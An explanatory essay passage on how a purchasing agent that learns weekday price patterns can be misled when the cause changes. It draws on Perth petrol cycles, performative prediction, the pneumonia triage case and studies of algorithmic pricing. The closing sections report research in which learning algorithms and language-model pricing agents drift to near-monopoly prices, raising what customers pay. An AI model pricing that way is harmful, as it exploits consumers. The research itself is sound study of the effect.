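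A test on past prices also assumes the buyer is a price-taker, because a simulated purchase can't change what sellers charged. Sellers who can react may take back part of the buyer's gain. In the simulated rental market of *Who Keeps the Gains from Personal AI Assistants?* (2026), AI assistants cut their users' spending by $13.7 per renter-day when sellers could not adapt, but by $8.7 when they could.

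### Are the conditions themselves causal claims?

Two of the four conditions are clearly causal. "The order does not move the price" means that P(price | do(order on Wednesday)) equals P(price | Wednesday), which the price history can't establish. "The process stays as it was" means that nothing will alter whatever produces the prices. So the agent needs some causal knowledge to justify its rule.

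Kleinberg and colleagues say that a pure prediction problem arises only under an assumption that removes the causal term, which they call an exclusion restriction. Their surgery example also needed causal judgements. They left out deaths in the first month because the operation might have caused them. They also considered whether the riskiest patients might have the most to gain from surgery, which would have weakened the case for operating on others instead. They found no sign of this, because visits for joint pain, physical therapy and joint injections did not vary significantly with predicted risk.

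Still, the agent only has to rule out one effect, or show that the effect is well below 18 per unit. An ordinary fact, such as the agent's tiny share of the market, may be enough. The agent doesn't have to explain the price, so it can act without deciding between A and B, finding out how the sellers coordinate or learning the delivery schedule. Lange and Kording defend this approach for agents in complex surroundings. They would put less weight on mathematical guarantees of finding the true causal model and more on models that are "good enough" to act on.

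The agent doesn't need to have this knowledge itself. A designer could check the size of the orders and install the Wednesday rule only for small buyers. A reinforcement learner can find out what Wednesday orders cost by placing some, and an agent that cares only about its next reward provably needs no model of what its actions lead to. But if nobody has checked the order size and the agent never tests the rule, the saving of 1,260 a week may be only luck.

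Longer price records give some evidence that the process is stable, though they can't show what a Wednesday order would do to the price. Suppose a break in the pattern has the same unknown probability every week, and every value from 0 to 1 is equally plausible at first. After n weeks without a break, the chance of one in the next week is 1/(n + 2), which is 10% after eight weeks and about 0.5% after 200. This calculation assumes that next week is like the others. Under B, a buyer who knew that the supplier's delivery contract was about to end would put the risk much higher, even after 200 weeks without a break.

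## What happens to the learned rule when the cause changes?

The process behind petrol prices in Perth has changed several times, and economists and public agencies have tracked the changes closely enough to show what happens to a rule like the buying agent's. From 2010 to 2015, petrol there was usually cheapest on Wednesdays and most expensive on Thursdays, as in the agent's records, but Wednesday is now usually the most expensive day.

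### How Perth's petrol prices came to jump on Thursdays

Byrne and de Roos (2019), in *Learning to Coordinate*, studied every station's daily price for regular unleaded petrol in Perth from January 2001 to January 2015, a total of 1,613,163 prices at 687 stations. The data come from FuelWatch, a state government scheme that publishes petrol prices. Each station must submit its price for the next day by 2 pm. The government publishes these prices from 2:30 pm, and each station must charge its submitted price for 24 hours from 6 am the next day. Retailers therefore choose their prices at the same time, once a day, and can check afterwards what their rivals chose.

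BP had the most stations, with about 22% of the total from 2005 to 2015. Caltex, Coles and Woolworths, the last two of which are supermarket chains, each had between 14% and 16%. Byrne and de Roos count a rise of at least 6 cents a litre in one day as a jump. At stations whose prices cycled, the average jump over the 15 years was 11.06 cents, the average daily cut between jumps was 1.28 cents, and the average cycle lasted 8.8 days.

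Until April 2009, the price jumps came on any day of the week, and the average cycle length varied between 7 and 35 days. An agent that averaged those prices by weekday would probably have found little to act on. Shocks stopped the cycle three times: when Coles entered the market in 2004, after Hurricanes Katrina and Rita in 2005, and during the oil price shock of 2008–09. BP restarted it each time. In April 2009 it did so by raising prices at all its stations on Wednesdays, and its rivals followed on Thursdays.

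This arrangement lasted four months. In August 2009 Caltex moved its price increases to Fridays, and the other companies followed. BP kept raising its prices on Wednesdays until November, so its prices were 10–15% higher than its rivals' for two days of every week. BP moved to Fridays in December, and without its lead the cycle became unstable.

In March 2010 BP skipped one Wednesday price rise and raised prices at 38 stations on Thursday instead. A week later BP went back to leading on Wednesdays with some of its stations, and Caltex, Woolworths and Coles raised prices on Thursday. About ten weeks after that, BP skipped another Wednesday. Caltex joined it on Thursday, but Coles and Woolworths waited until Friday, so they apparently still needed BP's Wednesday rise as a signal. BP went back to leading the following week and repeated the test five more times. In the next two tests, Coles and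 Woolworths raised prices on Thursday without the signal. BP stopped leading on Wednesdays in August 2012, after more than three years, and from then on the companies raised prices together on Thursdays.

Byrne and de Roos call these skipped weeks price experiments, and each was an intervention by BP. They found that wholesale costs, wider economic shocks and the companies' recent success in coordinating their price rises did not predict which weeks BP chose. This makes it less likely that some outside event explains both BP's choice and its rivals' response.

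The companies settled on the size of the daily cuts in a similar way. From March 2010 the large chains increasingly cut their prices by exactly 2 cents a day, or 12 cents between one jump and the next. With the cuts fixed, the price on Thursday determined the price on every other day. BP's Wednesday price signalled how high Thursday's should be. Until August 2012, each big rival's median Thursday price matched BP's Wednesday price in at least 90% of weeks. BP slowly raised its Wednesday margin over the wholesale price from 14.2 cents in March 2010 to 17 cents in July 2012, and margins on the other days rose too.

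The average margin was 4.85 cents before March 2010 and 10.01 cents afterwards. Coordination in Perth can't account for all of this, because margins were rising across Australia. Perth's additional increase over other cities was between 1.00 and 3.49 cents (19% to 64%), depending on which years and weeks are compared. Byrne and de Roos can't rule out that the companies also talked to each other, but they think the slow, uneven way BP's rivals adapted points to communication through prices.

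The Perth cycle was therefore a real case of A, the joint price rise. Drivers could use it without knowing any of this. *Calendar synchronization of gasoline price increases* (Noel, 2019) reports that in 2012 and 2013 the low always came on a Wednesday and the peak always on a Thursday, so "fill up on Wednesday" was a sound rule. The rule didn't protect drivers from the growing margin, which raised Wednesday prices too. It also failed in January 2011 at between 12 and 16 BP stations, which raised their prices on Wednesdays to lead the market. Drivers who filled up there on those days paid the highest price of the week.

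### How the cheap day moved

Sources give different cheapest days for Perth mostly because they describe different years. The dates below come from FuelWatch and the Australian Competition and Consumer Commission (ACCC), the national competition regulator.

| Period | Cheapest day | Day of the jump | Who moved first |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2010 to May 2015 | Wednesday | Thursday | BP |
| June 2015 to January 2020 | Monday | Tuesday | Caltex |
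| February 2020 to about September 2021 | Tuesday | Wednesday | Several companies |
| From about October 2021 | Every second Tuesday | Every second Wednesday | Ampol |
| By early 2023 to at least July 2026 | Tuesday | Wednesday | Not known |

Perth's weekly petrol price cycle changed suddenly in 2015. At the end of May, most Caltex stations began raising their prices earlier in the week, and the other major companies followed, according to the WA Government's *Monday is the new cheap day for Perth petrol*. The days when people were used to buying cheap petrol became the most expensive. The FuelWatch website had 691,288 visits in June, 38% more than in its previous record month, which the government attributed to media attention and confusion among motorists.

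In 2020, Perth's pattern of Tuesday petrol price rises faded over several weeks. The rise had usually been about 20 cents. WA Consumer Protection's *Perth weekly petrol price cycle disrupted* (2020) gives average rises of 14 cents for 28 January, 10 cents for 4 February and 7.2 cents for 11 February, as companies moved their increases to other days. FuelWatch's manager said it might take another week or so to see whether a new pattern would form. A new pattern did form, with prices jumping on Wednesdays.

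WA Consumer Protection (2021) announced in October that most of the major companies were moving to a fortnightly price cycle, which Ampol had started. FuelWatch asked the companies for a reason and got none. Someone who filled up every week could now get the lowest price only every other time, whichever day they chose.

The weekly cycle had returned by the first half of 2023. The ACCC's 2024 release *There are tools available to save money on fuel* describes Tuesday as the cheapest day in that period. The ACCC also lists five consecutive cycles in May and early June 2026, each with its low on a Tuesday and its high on the Wednesday after. Its *Weekly fuel price monitoring report* of 24 July 2026 also describes Wednesday as the typical high point. Tuesday is therefore still the low day, as it has been since February 2020, although the low came only every second Tuesday during the fortnightly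 cycle.

A rule can also stop working for one buyer while the average pattern continues. The ACCC's *Report on the Australian petroleum market* (2026) describes such a period in late 2025. Caltex's stations in Perth followed a fortnightly cycle from about mid-August to early October. Reddy Express stations stopped following any clear cycle in mid-September. The gap between the lowest and highest price at Shell stations shrank from 20–25 cents to less than 5 cents in October. The city's average price still reached its low every Tuesday. An agent that learned from the average but bought only from Shell would have lost most of its saving, and the average would not have shown the change.

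A rise in costs can outweigh the cycle too. Enciso's *Perth petrol price to be 35¢ a litre more expensive* reported an average of 193.8 cents a litre for a Tuesday in March 2026, during the war in the Middle East, up from 159.3 cents a week earlier. The average on the Friday in between was about 187 cents, so drivers who waited for Tuesday, usually the cheap day, paid nearly 7 cents a litre more than they would have on Friday.

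A weekday rule would be of little use in Australia's other large cities. The average cycle in Sydney, Melbourne and Brisbane lengthened from about four weeks in 2018 to about seven in 2023. Cycles in 2025 averaged about five weeks in Sydney, six in Melbourne, six and a half in Brisbane and two and a half in Adelaide, according to the ACCC. Individual cycles also vary in length. The last five the ACCC lists for Sydney lasted between 28 and 39 days, and the last five for Adelaide lasted between 14 and 32.

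Melbourne used to have a weekly cycle like Perth's. The economist David Byrne studied its breakdown with data from 2007 to 2013, and UNSW BusinessThink's *How petrol retailers coordinate prices to increase profits* summarises his account. Prices had jumped every Wednesday since 2005. Smaller retailers, particularly Woolworths, then began delaying their rises by some hours to win customers while the leaders' prices were higher. The dispute over these delays caused 18 months of instability, during which the jump moved to Thursday, Friday, Saturday and eventually Monday. The retailers ended it by adopting a longer and less regular cycle, in which a few stations raise prices first and the others follow over several days. In Perth, stations could change their prices only once a day, so retailers could not delay a rise by a few hours. Byrne thinks this is why they settled on a new pattern much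 faster.

Past stability was also a poor predictor of which city's cycle would survive the next shock. Byrne and de Roos found that between 2001 and 2015 the cycle collapsed several times in Perth but never in the other cities. But after the war began in February 2026, cycles mostly disappeared in Sydney, Melbourne, Brisbane and Adelaide, while Perth had its usual weekly jumps in May and June.

### What drivers saved by timing their purchases

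In *Petrol prices in December 2018 fall significantly*, the ACCC estimated that a Perth motorist who filled up once a week on the cheapest day could save about $520 a year compared with always filling up on the most expensive day. The corresponding savings were about $200 in Adelaide, $175 in Sydney, and $150 in Melbourne and Brisbane. Perth's figure is higher because its cycle offers a low price every week.

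Comparing with the most expensive day overstates the rule's benefit, since few people would always buy then by accident. If prices fall by the same amount each day, a driver who previously filled up on random days saves only half as much, or about $260 a year in Perth. A later ACCC estimate of savings, for 50 litres a week in 2023, ranges from $242 in Brisbane to $740 in Perth. It includes savings from both timing and choosing cheaper stations, so it doesn't show how much timing contributed.

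These are calculations from posted prices, but Noel had figures for the petrol sold each day in all five cities, so he could examine what motorists spent. He asked whether they spend more or less when a price cycle is tied to fixed days of the week. Sellers can time the jump just before busy days, while buyers can plan around a jump they expect. He found that buyers' planning had the larger effect and that motorists spent less. This is good evidence that following a rule can save motorists money even if they don't know the cause of the pattern, provided the cycle stays on the same days.

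Many drivers in Perth followed the cheap day when it moved. Countryman's *Savvy Perth drivers save $520 on petrol by filling up on Mondays* reports that when Monday was the cheapest day, about a quarter of the city's petrol was sold on Mondays and a tenth on Tuesdays. By the first half of 2023, Tuesday's share was about 30%. FuelWatch helped drivers by announcing the changes and sending alerts before each price jump.

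Someone who learned the Wednesday rule in 2012 and never checked it again would now pay more by buying on Wednesday instead of Tuesday. The average price rise from the bottom to the top of the cycle in Perth was 28.0 cents a litre in 2025. For someone buying 50 litres a week, the difference would be about $14 each time, or $728 over a year.

### What the buying agent loses when the jump moves

Suppose that A is true in the constructed market and that the sellers move their joint rise from Thursday to Wednesday. The price is now 120 on Wednesday, 117 on Thursday, and so on down to 102 on Tuesday. The agent's 70 units cost 8,400 under the Wednesday rule. They would cost 8,190 under its old habit of ordering on Thursdays, and 7,140 on Tuesday, the cheapest day. The rule used to save 1,260 a week, but it now costs 210 a week more than the old habit and 1,260 more than ordering on Tuesday.

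A move to Wednesday is the worst case, but every move turns the rule's advantage into a loss:

| Day of the jump | Wednesday price | Thursday price | Cheapest day | Wednesday rule's weekly loss against the best day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thursday | 102 | 120 | Wednesday | 0 |
| Friday | 105 | 102 | Thursday | 210 |
| Saturday | 108 | 105 | Friday | 420 |
| Sunday | 111 | 108 | Saturday | 630 |
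| Monday | 114 | 111 | Sunday | 840 |
| Tuesday | 117 | 114 | Monday | 1,050 |
| Wednesday | 120 | 117 | Tuesday | 1,260 |

Unless the jump comes on Thursday, Thursday is one daily cut cheaper than Wednesday, so the rule costs 210 a week more than the old habit. The loss against the best day depends on how far the jump moves and in which direction. The agent misses only the last cut if the jump comes one day later, but buys at the highest price if it comes one day earlier. Perth's change from Thursday to Tuesday in 2015 corresponds to a loss of 1,050 a week for a Wednesday buyer, and its change from Tuesday to Wednesday in 2020 to a loss of only 210 for a Monday buyer.

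How long the loss lasts depends on how the agent updates its averages. Suppose it has N weeks of old records, keeps all of them and adds each new week. Leaving noise aside, after k weeks with the jump on Wednesday its averages are

Wednesday: (102N + 120k) / (N + k)

Tuesday: (105N + 102k) / (N + k)

Tuesday looks cheaper once 18k exceeds 3N, or when k exceeds N/6. With eight weeks of old records, the agent switches after two bad weeks. With 200 weeks, it switches after 34, by which time it has paid 42,840 more than it would have by buying on the best day. A longer record makes the averages more precise but slower to change. The agent can avoid this delay by averaging only the most recent weeks, which makes its estimates noisier, or by using an alarm that detects a break in the pattern.

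Decisions that depend on the rule can cost more than the rule itself. Suppose that goods ordered on Wednesday need a day's storage and that the agent, relying on the pattern, leases storage for 500 a week. While the price jump stays on Thursday, ordering on Wednesday saves 1,260 a week, or 760 after rent. When the jump moves to Wednesday, the agent loses 210 + 500 = 710 a week compared with ordering on Thursdays without a lease. Going back to Thursdays would save the 210, but the agent would still have to pay the rent. If the goods can stay in storage for two days, the agent does better to order on Tuesdays, which saves 1,050 a week compared with the new Thursday price, or 550 after rent.

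Whether the lease was a mistake depends on its length and on how often such patterns change. An agent that signs for a year and never revisits its rule comes out ahead if the pattern lasts at least 26 weeks. Perth's cycle changed four times in the roughly 850 weeks between March 2010 and July 2026, or about once every four years. At that rate, if each change permanently moves the jump to another day, about 6 of the 52 weeks would be bad on average. The lease would still have an expected gain of about 30,700, so a causally blind agent would be right to sign it. A ten-year lease on the same terms would have an expected loss of about 85,000. Both figures are rough because the rate is based on only four changes in one city.

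### What knowing the cause would have told the agent to watch

If the agent had known that A was true, it would have watched the sellers. If it had known that B was true, it would have tracked the supplier's deliveries, and if C, its own orders. The agent can't tell from price records alone that any of these matters.

The sellers that lead deserve the most attention. When Perth's cycle changed in 2015 and 2021, one company moved first and the others followed, as had happened with Caltex in 2009. An agent that stores only the average price would see a smaller jump or an odd week and might treat it as noise. An agent that knew the sellers had to act together would compare them with one another. In early 2020, it could have seen companies stop raising prices on Tuesdays while Tuesday was still, on average, the most expensive day.

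It would also have watched for events that never appear in a price series, such as changes of ownership. Byrne and de Roos list several as reasons for ending their data at the start of 2015. Woolworths completed a sale of 45% of its stations to Caltex in February 2015, and Chevron sold its majority share in Caltex Australia in March. Caltex broke the pattern at the end of May. The timing doesn't prove a connection, and watching for ownership changes would have raised a false alarm in August 2017, when BP and Woolworths formed a joint venture but the jump stayed on Tuesdays for more than two more years. Still, the changes in early 2015 were a good reason not to sign a long storage lease then.

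A model of the cause also makes recovery faster. An agent that relies on weekday averages has to relearn seven separate numbers. Under A, all seven prices follow from the day of the joint rise. Once the agent is confident that the rise has moved to Wednesday, it can work out that Tuesday will be cheapest before seeing a full week of the new cycle. It shouldn't be confident too soon, though. In the week of BP's unsuccessful test in 2010, Coles and Woolworths raised their prices on Friday, then returned to Thursday the following week.

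"The sellers do it" may also be too vague a model. WA Consumer Protection says prices jump on Wednesday because by Tuesday they have fallen to wholesale or below, which retailers can't sustain. If low margins trigger the jump, a sudden rise in wholesale prices should bring it forward, but if the companies follow the calendar, it should stay on its usual day. Byrne and de Roos found that the low-margin account fitted Perth before 2010, when companies cut prices until they were close to cost and then raised them sharply. After that, the jump came every Thursday whatever the margin was. The ACCC likewise says that wholesale prices and underlying costs don't drive the cycles. An agent that relied on the low-margin account would have watched wholesale prices closely and still had no warning of the move in 2015.

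Even with the right model, the agent could not have predicted which day the companies would choose next. Perth's drivers have a simpler protection because they can look up tomorrow's prices after 2:30 pm. A driver who fills up whenever tomorrow's price is about to jump will buy at the bottom of the cycle, whatever the day, without learning anything about BP or Caltex. That rule has worked through every change since 2010, because prices still rose sharply and then fell gradually even when the day of the rise changed. But it depends on a law that makes stations commit to their prices a day ahead, and the buying agent's suppliers don't have to do that.

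## What if the agent's own decisions help to produce the pattern?

Drivers in Perth had little influence on the petrol cycle because the companies chose when prices would jump. In many markets, though, buyers do influence prices, so if enough of them follow the same rule, they can weaken or even reverse the pattern it relies on. This is called feedback, where an agent's decisions affect the data that it, or others like it, will learn from.

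### When other buyers learn the same rule

Suppose all buyers in the constructed market start by ordering on Thursdays. Each percentage point of demand that moves to Wednesday raises Wednesday's price by 0.18 and lowers Thursday's by 0.18. After m points have moved, the price gap between the two days is 18 − 0.36m.

| Demand moved to Wednesday | Wednesday price | Thursday price | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
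| 0% | 102 | 120 | 18 |
| 10% | 103.8 | 118.2 | 14.4 |
| 25% | 106.5 | 115.5 | 9 |
| 50% | 111 | 111 | 0 |
| 100% | 120 | 102 | −18 |

The first few buyers to switch days save almost the full 18. Once half the demand has moved, both days cost 111, so nobody gains by switching in either direction. All the buyers are still better off than when they paid 120, including those who never changed their habits. Each buyer may be a price taker on its own, but together they affect the price. If every buyer's software detects the pattern in the same week, they all pay 120 on Wednesday, while Thursday, when nobody buys, costs 102.

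Whether crowding removes a pattern depends on the cause. Many drivers in Perth buy on the cheap day, yet the companies still raise their prices together. Under B, a crowd of buyers might clear the old stock by Tuesday, and the supplier would then have no reason to offer 102 on Wednesday.

The economist Robert Lucas made the general argument in *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976). Governments were using statistical models fitted to past data to predict the effects of new policies. Lucas objected that the relations in those models partly reflect how people chose to behave under the old policies. When the policy changes, people have reason to behave differently, and the relations change too. One of his examples was the Phillips curve, the historical tendency of unemployment to be low when inflation is high. If a government keeps inflation high to reduce unemployment, workers and firms come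 to expect it and allow for it in wages and prices, so unemployment doesn't stay low.

The gap of 18 is a relation of this kind, because it holds only while most buyers order on Thursdays. But the Lucas critique gives no estimate of how far a relation will shift. If 1% of demand moves, the gap shrinks by 0.36, which a buyer can ignore.

*Does Academic Research Destroy Stock Return Predictability?* (McLean and Pontiff, 2016) followed 97 variables that published studies had reported as predictors of stock returns. Portfolios built on these variables earned 26% less between the end of the original study's data and its publication than in the study, and 58% less after publication. Few investors would have known about a pattern before publication, so McLean and Pontiff treat the 26% as an upper limit on the share of the original returns that came from researchers mistaking noise for a pattern.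 They attribute the other 32 percentage points to investors learning of the patterns and trading on them. The same comparison would have helped to explain why the Monday rule for stocks failed after 1987.

Jacobs and Müller (2020), in *Anomalies across the Globe*, studied 241 such patterns in 39 countries and found a reliable decline after publication only in the United States. Crowding could still explain this if trading on the patterns is harder elsewhere, but the result shows that publication alone doesn't end a pattern. Chen, Lopez-Lira and Zimmermann (2022), in *Does Peer-Reviewed Research Help Predict Stock Returns?*, used a computer to search 29,000 accounting ratios for ones that had predicted past returns. These ratios kept about half of their predictive power in later years, roughly the same as published predictors, although no journal had drawn attention to them. Some of the decline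 that McLean and Pontiff link to publication may therefore have other causes.

Crowding does most damage when buyers move together, and agents built on similar language models may do so. Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, gave seven models the same 64 trading scenarios. From each model's trades they removed the part that the gap between the price and the asset's true value could explain, and they correlated the rest. More capable models had more strongly correlated trades, whether or not the same company had made them. (The 21 pairs come from only seven models, so the evidence is weaker than the reported p-values suggest.)

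The correlation matters because of how averages behave. If N agents each have variance σ² and an average correlation ρ, the variance of their average action is

(1 − ρ)σ²/N + ρσ².

Adding agents shrinks the part of the variance that is divided by N but leaves ρσ² unchanged. In the seven-model panel, ρσ² was 0.010, about half of a single model's variance of 0.021, so the correlation was about 0.5. Suppose 1,000 buying agents each choose Wednesday with a probability of one half. If they choose independently, the share on Wednesday has a standard deviation of 1.6 percentage points, and the price gap stays close to zero. With a correlation of 0.5, the share has a standard deviation of about 35 points, and the price gap has one of nearly 13. The weekly pattern would be gone, but the two prices would still differ by large amounts in unpredictable directions.

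Acting alike isn't always harmful. In simulated markets, Ross and colleagues replaced traders that bought and sold at random with language models, and prices followed the true value more closely as the proportion of language models rose. The result reversed when every model received the same eight comments each round claiming that the displayed value was 25–30% too high. With only language models trading, the average pricing error was five to seven times as large as with random traders. Buying agents could make a similar shared error if many of them relied on the same outdated record of cheap Wednesdays.

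### Retraining on prices the agent has changed

Regular retraining might seem to solve the problem, since the agent would learn the new prices. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) examines when this works. A rule with parameters θ is in use, and the data that arrive while it is in use have a distribution D(θ) that depends on the rule. If ℓ(Z; θ) is the loss that the rule suffers on a data point Z, its expected loss is

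E[ℓ(Z; θ)], with Z drawn from D(θ).

The rule affects the expected loss in two ways, by changing the data and by determining how well the agent performs on them. An optimal rule minimizes the expected loss with both effects included. A stable rule performs at least as well as any other rule on the data it produces, so retraining would not change it. Retraining treats the latest data as fixed, so if it converges, it converges to a stable rule, which may not be optimal.

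Under C, the agent never settles on a day. It orders on Thursday, sees that Wednesday is cheapest and moves its order there. The price jump moves with the order, so Wednesday now costs 120 and the latest records show a low on Tuesday. After the next retraining the agent moves to Tuesday, then to Monday, and after seven moves it is back on Thursday. Each time, it expected to pay 102 but paid 120. All seven weekday rules are optimal, since they cost the same, but none is stable. The agent might wrongly conclude that the sellers keep moving their prices, although a single trial order should have made it suspect its own influence.

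A milder version of C does have a stable rule. Suppose the price without the agent would be 102 on Wednesday and 108 on Thursday, each unit the agent orders adds 0.3 to that day's price, and the agent can split its 70 units between the two days.

| Rule | Units on Wednesday | Units on Thursday | Wednesday price | Thursday price | Weekly bill |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All on Wednesday | 70 | 0 | 123 | 108 | 8,610 |
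| All on Thursday | 0 | 70 | 102 | 129 | 9,030 |
| Stable split | 45 | 25 | 115.5 | 115.5 | 8,085 |
| Optimal split | 40 | 30 | 114 | 117 | 8,070 |

The 45–25 split is stable because the price is the same on both days, so the records give the agent no reason to change. The 40–30 split is slightly cheaper because an extra unit on Wednesday also raises the price of the other Wednesday units, an effect the agent can't see by comparing the two prices. To find this split, the agent would have to know the 0.3, the causal effect of its own orders on the price.

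An agent that moves its whole order each week to the day that was cheaper settles on neither split. It alternates between the first two rows of the table and pays an average of 8,820 a week, 735 more than under the stable split. In this example, reacting fully to the latest prices does far more harm than keeping to a stable but suboptimal rule. If the agent moved only one unit a week towards the cheaper day, it would end up close to 45.

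Perdomo and colleagues prove that repeated retraining converges to a single stable rule if

ε < γ/β.

ε limits how far the data shift when the rule changes by one unit, γ measures how sharply the loss curves upwards around its minimum, and β limits how quickly the slope of the loss changes as the data or the rule changes. Each round then reduces the distance to the stable rule to at most εβ/γ times its previous value. The split order fails the condition however weakly the agent affects prices, because at given prices the agent's bill is linear in the split, so γ is zero. When the condition holds, ε is small and the loss doesn't change too abruptly with the data, stable and optimal rules are also close to each other.

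A price forecast can meet the condition. In the crowded market, suppose a service forecasts how much more Thursday will cost than Wednesday, and 2% of demand moves to Wednesday for each unit of forecast gap. The service first publishes a forecast of 18, so 36% of demand moves and the actual gap is 5.04. It retrains and publishes 5.04, so only about 10% moves and the gap is 14.37. The next gap is 7.65, and the gaps converge to 10.47, where the forecast equals the gap that results. For squared forecast error, γ and β are equal, so the condition is that ε is below 1. Here ε is 0.36 × 2 = 0.72, because each 1% of demand that moves narrows the gap by 0.36 and each unit of forecast gap moves 2%. If buyers respond twice as strongly, ε is 1.44. A forecast of 18 then moves 72% of demand and makes Wednesday 7.92 more expensive than Thursday. After the next forecast, all the buyers who moved return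 to Thursday, and the gap alternates between 18 and −7.92 for as long as the service keeps retraining.

### Patterns that earlier decisions left in the records

An agent can also learn a pattern that other people's earlier decisions produced. In the best-known case, researchers in the 1990s trained several models to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others at home. One model learned the rule that asthma lowers a patient's risk. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) explains that the data supported this rule because patients with a history of asthma usually went straight into intensive care, which worked so well that they died less often than other pneumonia patients.

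The rule correctly forecast risk for patients who would receive the usual care. But a triage system using it to decide on care would have classed asthma patients as low risk and sent more of them home, taking away the treatment that had kept their risk low. The system needed the risk of death if asthma patients were sent home, P(death | asthma, do(send home)), but had only P(death | asthma), estimated from patients whom doctors had treated intensively.

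Suppose, using invented figures, that 5% of asthma patients die with intensive care, 20% would die at home, and 11% of other patients die. The system would estimate the asthma patients' risk at less than half that of other patients and send them home. For every 1,000 asthma patients, deaths would rise from 50 to 200. Testing the system on held-out records would not have revealed the danger, because the asthma patients in those records had also received intensive care. If the system then retrained on the new deaths, it would learn that asthma is dangerous and admit such patients again. Their death rate would fall, and a later retraining could lead the system to send them home again, in the same kind of cycle as under C.

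The doctors recognized the problem because they knew how hospitals treated asthma. The researchers in the 1990s decided not to use a neural network, although it was the most accurate model, because it might have learned similar rules that nobody could see. Caruana and colleagues instead used a type of model that adds up a separate, visible contribution from each variable and from some pairs of variables. The asthma effect appeared again, and an expert could correct it by hand. Deleting the asthma variable from a less transparent model would be less reliable, because other variables, such as a patient's medication, might carry the same information.

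Purchasing records can mislead in the same way. Suppose one supplier is rarely late because a clerk calls it before every delivery. An agent that learns only that this supplier is reliable might stop the calls to save time.

### Sellers that misread their own price experiments

The patterns so far have misled the agents that use them, but a pricing algorithm that misreads a pattern can harm customers instead. Hansen, Misra and Pai (2021), in *Algorithmic Collusion*, simulated two competing sellers whose algorithms try out prices and learn which earn the most. Neither algorithm uses its rival's price, and each treats the rival's effect on its profit as random noise.

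A seller that charges p while its rival charges r sells 0.48 − 0.9p + 0.6r units, and production costs nothing. If both sellers understood the market and competed, they would charge 0.40, the Nash equilibrium price, at which neither could gain by changing its price alone. A monopolist that owned both would charge 0.80. The algorithms choose among 91 prices from 0.10 to 1.00. In its basic form, the method scores each price by its average past profit plus a bonus,

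√(2 ln t / n),

where t is the number of periods so far and n is how often the seller has tried that price. The seller then charges the price with the highest score, so it mostly uses prices that have paid well but returns now and then to those it has seldom tried.

At each of several noise levels, Hansen and colleagues ran 500 simulations of 2 million periods and looked at the last 1,000 periods. They also tested a simpler algorithm that picks a price at random 1% of the time and otherwise charges the price that has earned the most on average.

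| Signal-to-noise ratio | Median price | Simulations with the two prices less than one cent apart | Median price with random experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/10 | 0.47 | 3% | 0.42 |
| 1 | 0.64 | 25% | 0.41 |
| 2.5 | 0.70 | 54% | 0.41 |
| 10 | 0.75 | 69% | 0.41 |

The sellers end up near the competitive price when profits are noisy, but near the monopoly price when each experiment gives a clear result, though they have never communicated or looked at each other's prices. They end up near the monopoly price because their experiments become correlated. Two copies of the same algorithm with similar records tend to change their prices in the same direction at the same time.

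In an online appendix, Hansen and colleagues show with simple algebra why this misleads them. Suppose the two prices have always been equal. Each seller's sales then follow 0.48 − 0.3p, because the rival's matching price rise has sent back two thirds of the customers that its own rise drove away. A seller that takes this as the effect of its own price alone believes that raising it by 0.10 costs 0.03 units of sales. If it acted alone, the true cost would be 0.09. The best price for the demand it believes in is 0.48/(2 × 0.3) = 0.80, exactly what the monopolist would charge. If past prices were uncorrelated, the seller would estimate the 0.9 correctly, and the same reasoning would lead both sellers to 0.40. (The appendix calls the bias "upward" because the price coefficient is negative and moves towards zero.)

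The paper also proves that the correlation assumed in this algebra can arise by itself. With two possible prices and no noise, each seller tries each price once in the first two periods. Both sellers then have identical records, whether they tried the prices in the same order or in opposite orders. Because the algorithm follows fixed rules when there is no noise, they charge the same price in every later period. From then on they compare both charging the high price with both charging the low one. The high price earns more, so the share of periods in which they charge the low price falls towards zero.

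Neither seller is doing what is best for itself. If both charge 0.80, each earns 0.192 per period. A seller that cut its price to about 0.53 while the other stayed at 0.80 would earn 0.256. Both overlook this because their records contain few periods in which only one price moved. If they understood the market and competed, each would earn only 0.144, so their ignorance of cause and effect earns them more and makes their customers pay more.

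It is unclear how often this happens in real markets. If each period lasted 15 minutes, an example the paper gives, 2 million periods would take 57 years. The proof covers two identical sellers that set prices at the same moment, and Hansen and colleagues leave open how much noise or difference in timing would break the pattern. They also examined 830 products on Amazon. For the quarter of these products with the steadiest demand, judged by the flow of new reviews, the two top sellers' prices tended to be more closely correlated and higher relative to other sellers' prices. This fits the theory, but the data don't show which algorithms the sellers used or what their costs were, and a shared wholesaler could also make the two prices move together.

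### Language-model sellers that write about price wars

Agents built on language models also settle on high prices, but they see their rivals' prices and write down how they intend to respond. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024, last revised August 2026), Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer had two such agents compete for 300 periods. Each agent saw both sellers' prices and its own sales and profits for the last 100 periods, and wrote plans and insights to read in the next period. The researchers instructed each agent to maximize long-run profit and didn't mention collusion. The agents could communicate only through prices.

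The researchers tested GPT-4 with two sets of instructions, in 21 runs each. In one set, they repeated that the agent should not undermine profitability. In the other, they told it that pricing below the competitor usually sells more. The demand formula gives a competitive price of about 1.47 and a monopoly price of about 1.92. With the instructions that mentioned lower prices, the average price over the last 50 periods was 1.69. With those that stressed profit, the average was higher, and sometimes above the monopoly price. GPT-5.2, a much newer model, averaged 1.79 with the profit-focused instructions in February 2026, so the effect is not limited to GPT-4.

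Some of the written plans include warnings that cutting prices could start a price war. This is a possible cause of the pattern, since fear of retaliation is a standard explanation of how competitors keep prices high without an agreement. But only 239 of the 88,419 sentences in the plans, about one in 370, mention a price war. By the researchers' measure, 221 of those are closer in meaning to avoiding a price war than to starting one.

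Fish and colleagues tested whether an agent's stated reasons affected its behaviour. They returned to an early period of each run, replaced an agent's plans with a sentence about avoiding a price war, and let it choose a price again. Over 3,024 trials, prices were on average 0.039 higher than in the original runs, or about 5% of the monopolist's markup over cost by the paper's estimate. The researchers intervened directly on the text, but they changed two things at once, because they also erased the agent's insights in case these contradicted the new plan.

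A second set of 4,032 trials helps to separate the effects of the two changes. The researchers erased the insights in the same way but inserted a sentence about undercutting the competitor, and prices fell by 0.038. Erasing the insights can't by itself explain why prices rose in one set and fell in the other. Changing the content of the plan made a difference of about 0.077.

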